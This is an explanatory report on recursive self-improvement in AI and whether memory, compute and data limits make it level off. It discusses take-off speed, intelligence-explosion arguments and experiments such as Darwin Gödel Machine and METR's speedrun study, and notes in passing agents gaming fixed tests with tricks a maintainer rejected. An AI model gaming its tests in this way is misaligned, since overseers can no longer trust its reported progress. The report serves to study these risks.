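# Self-improving AI and resource limits: whether growth in memory and capability levels off, and what that means for take-off speed

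## What self-improvement, ceiling and take-off speed mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more. The process may be partial, slow or limited. On some accounts it may also run away, with each generation of systems building a more capable one until AI is far beyond human ability. Every such system runs on physical chips, with finite memory, computing power and data to learn from. If these limits make growth level off, the timing and the level reached matter a great deal. There seems to be no standard published model of how memory grows in a self-improving AI, so an answer has to draw on measurements of how AI improves with scale, trends in chip supply, and growth models that economists first built for whole economies.

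The statistician I. J. Good made the argument for a runaway process in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The argument assumes, without stating it, that each better machine will design a better one in turn, as Ord (2026) spells out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good's definition doesn't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes.

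The term "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, trace it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, though they are not certain that he coined it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives the example of asking an AI for a better algorithm than X for storing, associating and retrieving memories. This looks like any other programming job, except that the AI uses X for its own memories. If it finds a better algorithm, it can rewrite its own code to use it, and then approach the next problem with a better mind. Yudkowsky contrasts this with the invention of farming, which fed more inventors but did not change their brains.

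Other writers use the term more loosely or more strictly. Ord counts everything from humans doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon die away. Favaro and Clark, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. The looser sense suits a question about limits better because it leaves open whether the gains grow or die away.

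### How developers train, run and improve a model

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, a program feeds the model data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. This takes a great deal of calculation, or compute. More training compute, more data and better training methods each tend to make a model more capable.

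Running the model takes additional compute for every response. The weights stay fixed, and the chips use them to work out a response to each new request. A company that wants ten thousand copies of a model working at once needs the hardware to hold and run them.

Improving models means finding better methods for the next one. Researchers propose a change, test it in trial training runs and keep what works. The trials use what economists of AI call experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% went to experiments. This research raises algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one measure Cunningham and colleagues give, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in predicting text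 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Self-improvement mostly happens at this third stage. An AI that writes research code or runs experiments helps to build its successor and need not change its own weights.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who discuss self-improving AI often confuse four claims of very different strength. Cunningham and colleagues' definitions help to distinguish them.

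| Claim | Term | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps AI research | Feedback loop | What a system puts out today goes back in as an input tomorrow |
| AI can do all of AI research | R&D automatability | AI on its own makes improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost |
| Progress accelerates by itself | Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to keep speeding up progress, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute |
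| Capability becomes infinite | Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in a finite time |

Most technologies have a feedback loop somewhere, and AI has had one for a long time, but a loop's effect can be small. Yudkowsky gives the example of a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond paying $500 a year. If he spends the $500, his income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there. If he reinvests it each year, his wealth grows exponentially. Even then, he has not reached self-sustaining acceleration in the sense used by Cunningham and colleagues, because his money still grows at 5% a year. He would need an interest rate that rose with his balance.

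Yudkowsky also suggests a good test for telling a strong loop from a weak one, which is to change the output and see how the rate of progress changes. Chip-making has a feedback loop because chip engineers use computers. Suppose that Intel's engineers in 2008 had received computers from 2018, sealed so that they could not copy the design. Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time of computing power would have fallen from eighteen months to about seventeen, which would make this a weak loop. He did not work at Intel and said he was open to correction.

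Full automation may not bring acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues say Good was wrong to claim that it "unquestionably" would. In a laboratory staffed entirely by AI, each new idea may still take more work than the last, or research may have to wait for chips. Acceleration also doesn't require full automation. It depends on how much a gain in capability speeds up the search for the next one, and that effect could in principle be large while people still do part of the work. Automatability doesn't guarantee automation either, since regulation or slow adoption could keep humans in jobs that AI could do.

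The last claim is mostly a feature of the equations. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literally infinite capability, and the model must stop fitting before the date at which its equations give an infinite value. He also shows that growth can accelerate without ever becoming infinite, since some growth laws grow faster than any exponential and still give a finite value at every date. Evidence for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore not evidence for an explosion in the strict sense. It may not even be evidence that acceleration will last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the process it is good at and then stalls on the rest.

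### Ceilings, bottlenecks and slowing

A ceiling is a level that a quantity cannot pass however long the process runs, while a bottleneck is a scarce input that holds down the rate of progress as other inputs grow. In a car park with 200 spaces and one entrance barrier, the ceiling is 200 cars. The barrier is the bottleneck because it limits how fast the car park fills. A second barrier would speed this up but would not add any spaces.

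Cunningham and colleagues give examples of a ceiling and a bottleneck in AI research. The ceiling applies to a kernel, a low-level routine that carries out a calculation on a chip. If the kernel already uses the chip at 50% efficiency, improving it can at most double its efficiency, which is a low ceiling. For the bottleneck, they take a model whose computing bill comes from two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each makes up half the bill, overall efficiency would only double even if AI made its half free. From inside the loop, this looks exactly like a ceiling, but progress starts again when somebody finds a way to improve the other half.

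The same confusion arises over the shape of a growth curve. A child's height reaches a plateau, flattening out in the late teens towards a level it will not pass. If someone puts £100 a month into a drawer, the total grows by 100% in the second month and by under 1% a month after ten years, but it will eventually pass any given sum. This is proportional growth slowing without a ceiling, and over a short stretch of data it can be hard to tell from a plateau.

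If there is a plateau, its height matters more than its existence. Ord points out that exponential growth usually turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which flattens once a limiting factor takes over. He thinks an intelligence explosion could easily follow the same pattern. But if the plateau is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, the steep part of the curve covers nearly everything people care about.

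### Take-off speed

Take-off speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The best-known scale comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Kokotajlo summarises it in an article for the research project AI Impacts, a slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

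Bostrom's scale measures time but gives no clear way to tell when take-off has begun or ended. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition that could be checked against economic statistics. By this definition, take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At a steady 3% a year, doubling takes more than two decades.

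Christiano and Bostrom mean quite different things by "slow". If the world economy doubled in four years and then again in one, the take-off would be slow by Christiano's test. But the whole upheaval might take five years, which is only moderate on Bostrom's scale. How reassuring a "slow take-off" is therefore depends on whose definition the writer is using.

A take-off faster than Christiano's "slow" appears to have few precedents. Kokotajlo searched estimates of historical world output for any doubling that came without an earlier doubling in at most four times as many years. He found two apparent cases, and none since 3000 BC. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, though it had never before doubled in four thousand years or less. Another case probably occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, but records from that period are sparse.

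However, output is an imperfect measure of AI progress. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an economy in which the AI-driven part starts out tiny but grows steadily faster than the rest. Total output barely changes until AI is close to transforming everything, and then it jumps, even though the technology improved slowly. Rapid progress in AI may also fail to show up in output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that the wider economy pays for, and the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones. Research ability is therefore a more direct measure of self-improvement, and world output is better treated as a sign of AI's impact.

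### The argument for an early plateau

The argument that self-improving AI will level off early, meaning before it goes far beyond human research ability, can be stated in four premises.

1. Each further gain in capability takes more memory, compute or data.
2. The supply of memory, compute and data is limited, both in how fast it can grow and in how much there can be.
3. Software improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.
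4. Better software cannot stand in for missing hardware for long.

The first two premises are not enough, because they imply a ceiling without determining how high it is. To take invented numbers, suppose that each step up in capability takes ten times as much compute as the one before, and that the world can never supply more than a million times what AI uses today. Six steps remain if software doesn't improve, but nine remain if better software cuts the compute needed for every step by a factor of a thousand. The premises also don't determine whether the sixth step is a little above human ability or vastly above it.

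Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, analysed how limits on computation restrict self-improving software. People who believe in a fast take-off can accept that such limits exist. Yudkowsky, for example, accepts that there are ultimate physical limits and calls them "pretty damned high".

Premise 2 also contains two separate limits. A limit on total hardware affects how high capability can go, while a limit on how fast factories can add hardware affects how quickly it gets there, and therefore take-off speed. The second limit can loosen as AI improves, because more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their fuller model, but note that it runs more slowly than the software loop.

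Premise 3 weakens the software loop. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues call this case "fizzling out", but growth need not stop. In the simplest growth equation, such a loop can still produce growth in proportion to the square of time, which eventually passes every level. Premise 3 alone therefore doesn't imply a ceiling. When it is combined with the first two premises, software contributes less over time and further gains depend increasingly on adding hardware. Those gains dwindle when the hardware stops growing.

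Testing a new idea takes experimental compute, and under premise 4 nothing can replace those tests. A million AI researchers would then have to share the chips that a thousand would have used, so software progress would depend on hardware too, however clever the researchers were. Capability would therefore level off soon after the supply of chips stopped growing. Someone who rejects both premise 3 and premise 4 can consistently accept the other two and expect a fast take-off that ends at a ceiling far above today's capability.

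## How AI systems rewrite their own code, and where the gains have stopped

An AI system can improve itself by rewriting the program around its model, changing the model's weights, or training a successor. The program includes the instructions, tools and notes that turn the model into an agent able to work towards a goal over many steps. Existing agents rewrite this program without help once people have chosen a goal and a test, and they change model weights in narrow settings. The closest published case to training a successor is a system that handled the later stages of one model's training, within limits that people had set.

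### From proofs to experiments

The strictest design for a self-rewriting program is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility, meaning its expected score on a measure set at the start. This rule guards against harmful rewrites, but it also excludes every improvement that the machine cannot prove. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no version was feasible until capable language-model agents arrived, and the versions that then appeared did not require proofs.

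*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why it is hard to prove that a change to an AI system's code will improve it. Whether an extra tool for running tests helps a coding agent depends on the model's training and on the task, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse an agent in another. Nobody can settle this by reasoning from the source code, so the paper replaces proof with experiment, testing changes by trial much as evolution does.

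The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. The program then repeats four steps.

1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. Agents with high scores and few offspring have better odds, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. This produces a new agent.
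3. The new agent takes a coding test, starting with 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the strongest agents face 200 in all.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even when it scores lower than its parent.

A run of 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, took about two weeks, or roughly four hours for each new agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call the fees for using commercial models "significant". The starting agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench problems it faced, and the best of its descendants solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the starting agent scored 14.2% and the best one 30.7%. The changes were ones a competent engineer might make. Later versions could view part of a file instead of the whole, and could make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best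 one.

Two of the final agent's ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but the line went on to beat every earlier agent. The archive matters because of drops like these. In a comparison run without one, each agent could build only on the latest version, and a single bad change made later improvements harder.

In another comparison, which bears more directly on self-improvement, the original agent made all the changes, so the agents got better but the one modifying them did not. Gains came early and then tapered off quickly. The full version kept improving for longer, which suggests that better coding agents were also better at producing better coding agents. The evidence is modest, from 80 rounds on two tests, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether the gains would have continued in a longer run.

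The program could not alter its own search procedure, and the model inside it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run, was not retrained. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19.0% in the starting agent and 59.5% in the best evolved agent. The improvements therefore carried over to a better model and helped it more than the older one. A plateau reached with one model may therefore not hold for the next.

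Several later systems change this design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the promise of all its descendants. This makes sense given those two dips. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that it has made gains in more than one field.

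Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that current self-improvement "consistently saturates" and that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve. The second claim is slightly at odds with the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison run, in which a fixed modifier did worse. That run suggests the system did get better at improving itself, but nothing in the results shows that the gain was large enough to sustain itself.

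### Google's code and a model's own weights

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works on code that Google uses. It runs on Google's Gemini models and evolves programs by proposing variants and keeping those that test well. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites two of its results. It sped up an important kernel in Gemini's training by 23%, and it found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide compute.

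This is a feedback loop, since Gemini helped speed up the training of later Gemini models. But it is a weak one, because a faster kernel shortens only the part of training that uses it, and Google can recover that 0.7% only once. For the effect to compound, the savings would have to produce a Gemini that found even larger savings.

A model that changes its own weights can lose earlier learning, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. SEAL, which researchers at MIT described in 2025, has a language model write its own training examples and then update its weights on them. The model can take in new information this way, but its performance on earlier material drops as the updates accumulate. This happens because the same weights store old and new learning, so an update that improves one can damage the other. Keeping a copy of the old weights only partly helps, because the copy lacks the new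 information and the updated model is still worse on the earlier material.

The system that came nearest to training a successor is A-Evolve-Training, which Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. The system took a model with 30 billion weights through post-training, the stage that follows the main training on large amounts of text. Over four rounds and several weeks, it proposed changes to the data and methods, launched training runs and decided what to keep, all without human intervention. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the top human entry had 0.87, and came 8th of about 4,000. But people had chosen the objective, the range of things it could try and the model it started from, so it did much less than build a successor from nothing.

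### What $10,000 bought in the NanoGPT speedrun

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. None of the results above identifies this budget.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 successive records.

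To estimate how much human work the records took, METR interviewed two of the most active contestants. They had spent about 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, mostly on ideas that failed. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record, and raised the model's figures because they were lower than the contestants' own. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. On the same assumptions, the whole contest had taken about $250,000 worth of work.

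METR then ran six AI models, each as an agent working alone. They started from record 78, set in March 2026, which trained the model in 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days on model fees and experiments combined.

Two of the models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but METR found no gains when it timed their programs again. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. At the human rate, $10,000 would have bought a speed-up of about 4%.

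Returns fell within the first few thousand dollars of spending. The older models' gains leveled off, but the newer models' gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget added about as much as the one before, with no visible ceiling.

Some of the gains were also worth less than they looked. The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70% of the ideas from the two best agents were good enough to accept, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He rejected tricks that were unlikely to work elsewhere, such as stopping the training of part of the model just before the model reached the target. He said much of the rest was "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely by changing a few settings, but it also found a faster way to load data, which the maintainer liked best.

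The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if a 1% gain costs $1,000 of human work, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The comparison is also uneven, because the agents' budgets included experiments while the human figure left out compute. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' spending. METR thinks a better set-up would have wasted less, but doubts it would have changed the horizons much, because the agents' gains had already started to slow.

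Some of the study's conditions put the agents at a disadvantage. Record 78 already contained improvements that AI had found, so some of the easy ones were no longer available. The Decoder, an AI news site, noted that METR had not tested the newer models Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which had all been released by the time its article appeared. The agents also worked alone. People and agents working together might do better than either alone, though METR notes that in some earlier research they did worse than people alone.

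As the human contestants cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half, the cost of each further 1% gain stayed about the same. Both contestants whom METR interviewed thought that good ideas were getting scarcer, but that their own better tools and intuitions had kept the cost from rising. This counts against the premise that software improvements get harder to find faster than researchers get better at finding them, at least over one doubling of speed in one small contest. METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider range. In the contest's early months, a 1% gain had cost only about $200, because contestants could borrow methods that others had already invented.

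Agents have shown a similar pattern on real AI research tasks. *ResearchGym* (2026) found that most gains came early and that progress typically levelled off after about nine hours. After that, agents spent much of their budget on retries, debugging and repeats of earlier experiments. A likely reason is that they lost track of what they had done as text piled up in their working memory. Better memory might therefore postpone this kind of plateau.

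### Why one agent runs out before a series of agents does

Cunningham and Shetty offer a simple model of why agents start fast and then stall. Possible improvements are apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches, while a human is slower but can reach all of them. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

λ·e^(−hX − aY) + (1 − λ)·e^(−hX)

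where X is spending on people, Y is spending on agents, and h and a are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can. However much goes on agents, the second term doesn't move.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot can reach 20% of the apples and searches ten times as fast per dollar as a human. With suitable search rates, $1,000 would get the robot 13% of the apples and the human 10%. They would be even at just under $2,000. After $5,000, the robot would have nearly all of the 20% it can reach, and the human would have 39%.

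So running an agent twice does not do twice the work. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that in March 2026, agents working on a well-studied problem were worth between a week and a month of skilled human work before they stalled. The gains also depend on the starting point. In the same month, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to his own training program over two days. It kept about 20 of them and cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but agents had not already worked through his program as they had the speedrun.

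The model assumes the stall by fixing the agent's reach, which is reasonable for one agent with one set of weights. Over several generations, reach can grow, because improvements to AI are themselves apples and help to build a taller robot. Cunningham and Shetty show that progress then sustains itself if each step up in reach exposes enough new apples to raise the next robot by more than another step. If the apples thin out higher up, each generation adds less. A flat curve for one agent is very little evidence about which of these will happen. Finding out would require comparing successive generations on the same problem. METR's results for six models are a start, because the older models found nothing and the newer ones found something.

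### Whether a loop needs news from outside

Tests made the gains in this section possible. Chen and colleagues build their survey around this dependence and distinguish bounded self-refinement from open-ended improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed external test. In open-ended improvement, the system also changes the test or the process by which it improves, and has no fixed external check to guide it. Nearly all the papers they surveyed describe bounded self-refinement. The Darwin Gödel Machine is also bounded, even though it rewrites its own code, because people chose its tests and search procedure.

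"Bounded" describes the test and does not imply low ability. Chen and colleagues call such loops convergent, meaning that they settle down. A score out of 100 must eventually level off. But the speedrun has kept the same target since 2024, and contestants now reach it 33 times faster.

The best-known argument for a limit comes from the researcher Hector Zenil. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, a language model that trains on its own output cannot improve without limit unless it has a lasting supply of new information from outside or can build symbolic models, which are explicit rules or programs that explain the data. The argument assumes that the system learns from examples, as today's language models do, and that the supply of new outside information dwindles to nothing.

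A related effect, model collapse, makes the conclusion plausible. Suppose one sentence in ten thousand in a model's training data concerns a rare disease. If the model writes five thousand sentences to train its successor, it may well leave the disease out, and the successor then has no way to learn about it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang review evidence that models trained on earlier models' output lose variety in this way from one generation to the next, and that even a small share of such data can do harm.

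Zenil's assumption about outside information fails for most of the systems described here. When an agent runs a program and times it, the result does not depend on the model's judgement of the program. A test suite can reject mistakes that the model would have missed, and a proof checker can reject false steps in mathematics. Chen and colleagues rank these kinds of feedback, with formal checkers at the top and a model's judgement of its own work at the bottom, and find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the feedback ranks higher. Without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Zenil's argument is therefore a serious objection to self-improvement in a model that only rereads and retrains on its own output, but a much weaker one for an agent that keeps running new experiments.

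A fixed test can still become uninformative. According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests. An agent that improves only by passing such tests may be getting better at something slightly different from programming. A-Evolve-Training had the same problem when, partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs but its results on the outside target stopped improving. The system detected this and began to count a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. Chen and colleagues regard this as the first sign in practice that a loop can detect when its own measure has become unreliable, but the system could do so only because it had a second measure for comparison.

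Nobody knows how much outside signal a self-improvement loop needs to keep improving, and Chen and colleagues list this as an open problem. That signal is harder to get for some kinds of work. Timing two programs shows which is faster, but no comparably easy test shows which research question is worth a year's effort, and people still make most of those choices.

Even where a test exists, it can take a lot of compute, since a proper trial may need a full training run. An agent can therefore propose changes to an AI system far faster than it can try them. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) partly addresses this with a model that ranks untested ideas so that the agent runs the most promising ones first. Agents that used it got better results from the same budget, although each trial still used as much compute as before.

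## The four kinds of memory in an AI system and what more of each buys

An AI system has four kinds of memory, and upgrading its storage means something different for each. Adding memory is therefore a less easy fix than it looks for agents that lose track of their work.

| Kind | What it is | How an AI could get more | What more of it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training sets | Train a larger model | Room for more facts and skills |
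| Working memory | The text a model can attend to at once, and a cache of intermediate results for that text | Raise the limit on length and find chip space for the cache | A longer document or task in view |
| External memory | Notes, files and databases that an agent writes and later reads | Save more files | A longer record of past work |
| Memory hardware | Physical chips and disks | Buy or build more | Space for the other three |

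An agent can add to its external memory in a second by saving a file, but to get more weights it would have to train a new model, which can take months and many chips.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also distinguishes between text and cache within working memory. Any later model can read text, but only the model that produced a cache can use it, even if the cache is stored on disk. A self-improving AI that replaced its weights would therefore keep its notes but have to recompute its cache from scratch.

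### A few bits for each weight

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model's weights can hold. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each mostly random details such as a birth date, birth city and university, and trained models only on their biographies. Nobody can work out an invented person's birthday from general knowledge, so a model that gives it correctly must have stored it. From each model's accuracy, Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the fewest bits that could hold what it had learned, and divided by the number of weights.

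Models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight when training presented each fact about 1,000 times, and about 1 bit with 100 presentations. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that this is more than all the facts in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

Models often store well under 2 bits per weight because of their training data. When each fact was shown 100 times but only one-eighth of the training text was useful and the rest was junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the drop to a factor of 2. An AI that chose or labelled training data better could therefore fit more knowledge into the same number of weights, up to the 2-bit limit.

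Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight, with a different test. They trained small models on sequences of random tokens (the units of text a model reads, usually words or parts of words). Random sequences contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers calculated how many fewer bits it would take to write down the data with the model's help than without it. As they added data, this difference grew until it levelled off at the 3.6-bit figure.

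Doubling the space for each weight from 16 bits to 32 raised its average capacity only from 3.51 bits to 3.83, so twice the memory hardware stored about 9% more.

These figures depend on the test. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar experiment with random labels and found only about 0.78 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which summarises earlier work, gives a range of 2 to 4 bits. The studies agree more closely that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. A model of fixed size can therefore hold only a limited number of facts.

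A model can still become more capable after it reaches that ceiling. When random data exceed capacity, the model fails to store the surplus. But when Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they were full, then began to memorise less and pick up patterns that also applied to new text. Performance on new text got worse as the amount of training data approached capacity, then improved quickly once the data clearly exceeded it. One explanation the researchers give is that a model without room to store each example separately has to use the same weights for many examples.

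Arithmetic shows why this can be an advantage. There are 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, and a model could use a lot of weights memorising them all. The procedure for addition takes far less room and also works for sums that were not in the training data.

Large models are a long way past this point. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion weights whose training text took up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth the size of that text. If a full set of weights stopped a model from improving, models of this kind would have stopped very early in their training. How much capability a larger model adds depends more on scaling laws than on bits of storage.

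### Working memory and the space it takes on a chip

A language model writes one token at a time. For every token in the text so far, each layer of the model calculates a "key" and a "value", two lists of numbers that help it find and use relevant earlier text. The model would waste a great deal of compute if it calculated them all again for each new token, so the chip keeps them in a cache. Its size in bytes is

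2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because the chip stores both a key and a value. Key-value heads are the separate sets of keys and values within a layer, and the head size is the number of entries in each key or value.

Take a model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number. Each token adds 327,680 bytes to the cache, so a text of 131,072 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, needs about 43 gigabytes. The weights take up 140 gigabytes.

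All conversations can share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own cache. The caches for four full-length conversations would take up 172 gigabytes, more than the weights. A single million-token conversation would need 328 gigabytes. Better software can shrink the cache, but in a plain design like this one, a company that wants many agents working on long tasks can easily use more of its chip memory for caches than for the model.

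More chips let a company run more copies of a model or give each copy a longer text, but they don't change the same model's answers to the same text. Whether a longer text helps depends on what the model must do with it.

*TIDE* (2026) tested this by varying how many of its own recent steps an agent could see. Nearly all the benefit came from the last five steps. In FrozenLake, a simple puzzle about crossing a grid, several models did worse with their history in view than without it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites other work in which performance dropped sharply as the text grew, long before it reached the model's official limit. The drop depended on where the relevant passage was in the text and how hard the task was.

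Recalling facts seems to be easier. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) gave models questions about a history of 50 sessions totaling about 122,000 tokens. A strong model with the full history in its context window answered nearly all of them correctly. These questions required little beyond finding the right fact, whereas the agents in *TIDE* had to plan. A long working memory can therefore be reliable for looking things up and still add little to reasoning.

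Developers already treat this space as scarce. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test in which experimenters control how much the text grows, compares several ways to save space. These include deleting old material by fixed rules and letting the agent write a program that calls its tools, so that only the final result enters its working memory. An agent can also move material into files, where the limits of external memory apply.

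### What happens when an agent keeps everything

Files take up little disk space. *Agent Memory* (2026) measured several memory systems as they accumulated a user's history, and one needed only about 12 megabytes. More than 80,000 stores of that size would fit on a one-terabyte disk. Lookups also took about as long in a large store as in a small one. Disk space is therefore unlikely to stop an agent from benefiting from its experience.

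Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested how the choice of which past cases to keep affects an agent's performance. One agent answered clinicians' questions about patient records, another planned a car's path, and a third identified attacks on a network. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model by current standards. Each agent worked through between 1,200 and about 2,400 tasks, retrieving one to four similar past cases as examples for each. The table gives the success rate, with the final number of stored cases in brackets.

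| What the agent keeps | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cases it started with | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Cases that an AI judge approves | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Cases that pass a check against the right answer | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
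| The same, with deletion of unused or unhelpful cases | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Keeping everything gave the worst result for all three agents, although the difference was tiny for network attacks. Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task resembled a stored one, the agent tended to copy the stored output, whether or not it was correct. When the agent copied a mistake, it saved the result as another example to copy.

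When the agents deleted cases, they did about as well or better with between a tenth and a quarter as many. But this depended on a judge with access to the right answers, which an agent doing original research would rarely have. With the AI judge, deletion often made the agents perform worse. The network agent's success rate fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when it deleted cases that the AI judge rated unhelpful.

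### What happens when an agent rewrites its notes

Many agents have a model condense their experience into a set of lessons, which saves space and should make the notes more general. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can go wrong. An agent working through AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday applications such as email, rewrote all its notes after each task. After 60 steps the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it would have had without any notes.

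The researchers call this context collapse. In their own system, each lesson is a separate entry with counters for how often it helped or misled the agent, and an update changes only the entries that need it. The system raised an agent's average score from 42.4% to 59.5% on AppWorld, where the agent could run its code to see whether an attempt had worked. It lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3% on a task of labelling terms in financial documents, where the agent had no such check.

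Notes can also get worse gradually. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. They gave the model the correct solutions one at a time and had it revise its lessons after each. After several rounds it could solve only about 54% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19. The material was correct in both cases, so the damage came from repeated rewriting.

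In a further test, they gave four models full control over their own notes. The models could inspect, revise and delete whatever they liked.

| Model | Without memory | At its best | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

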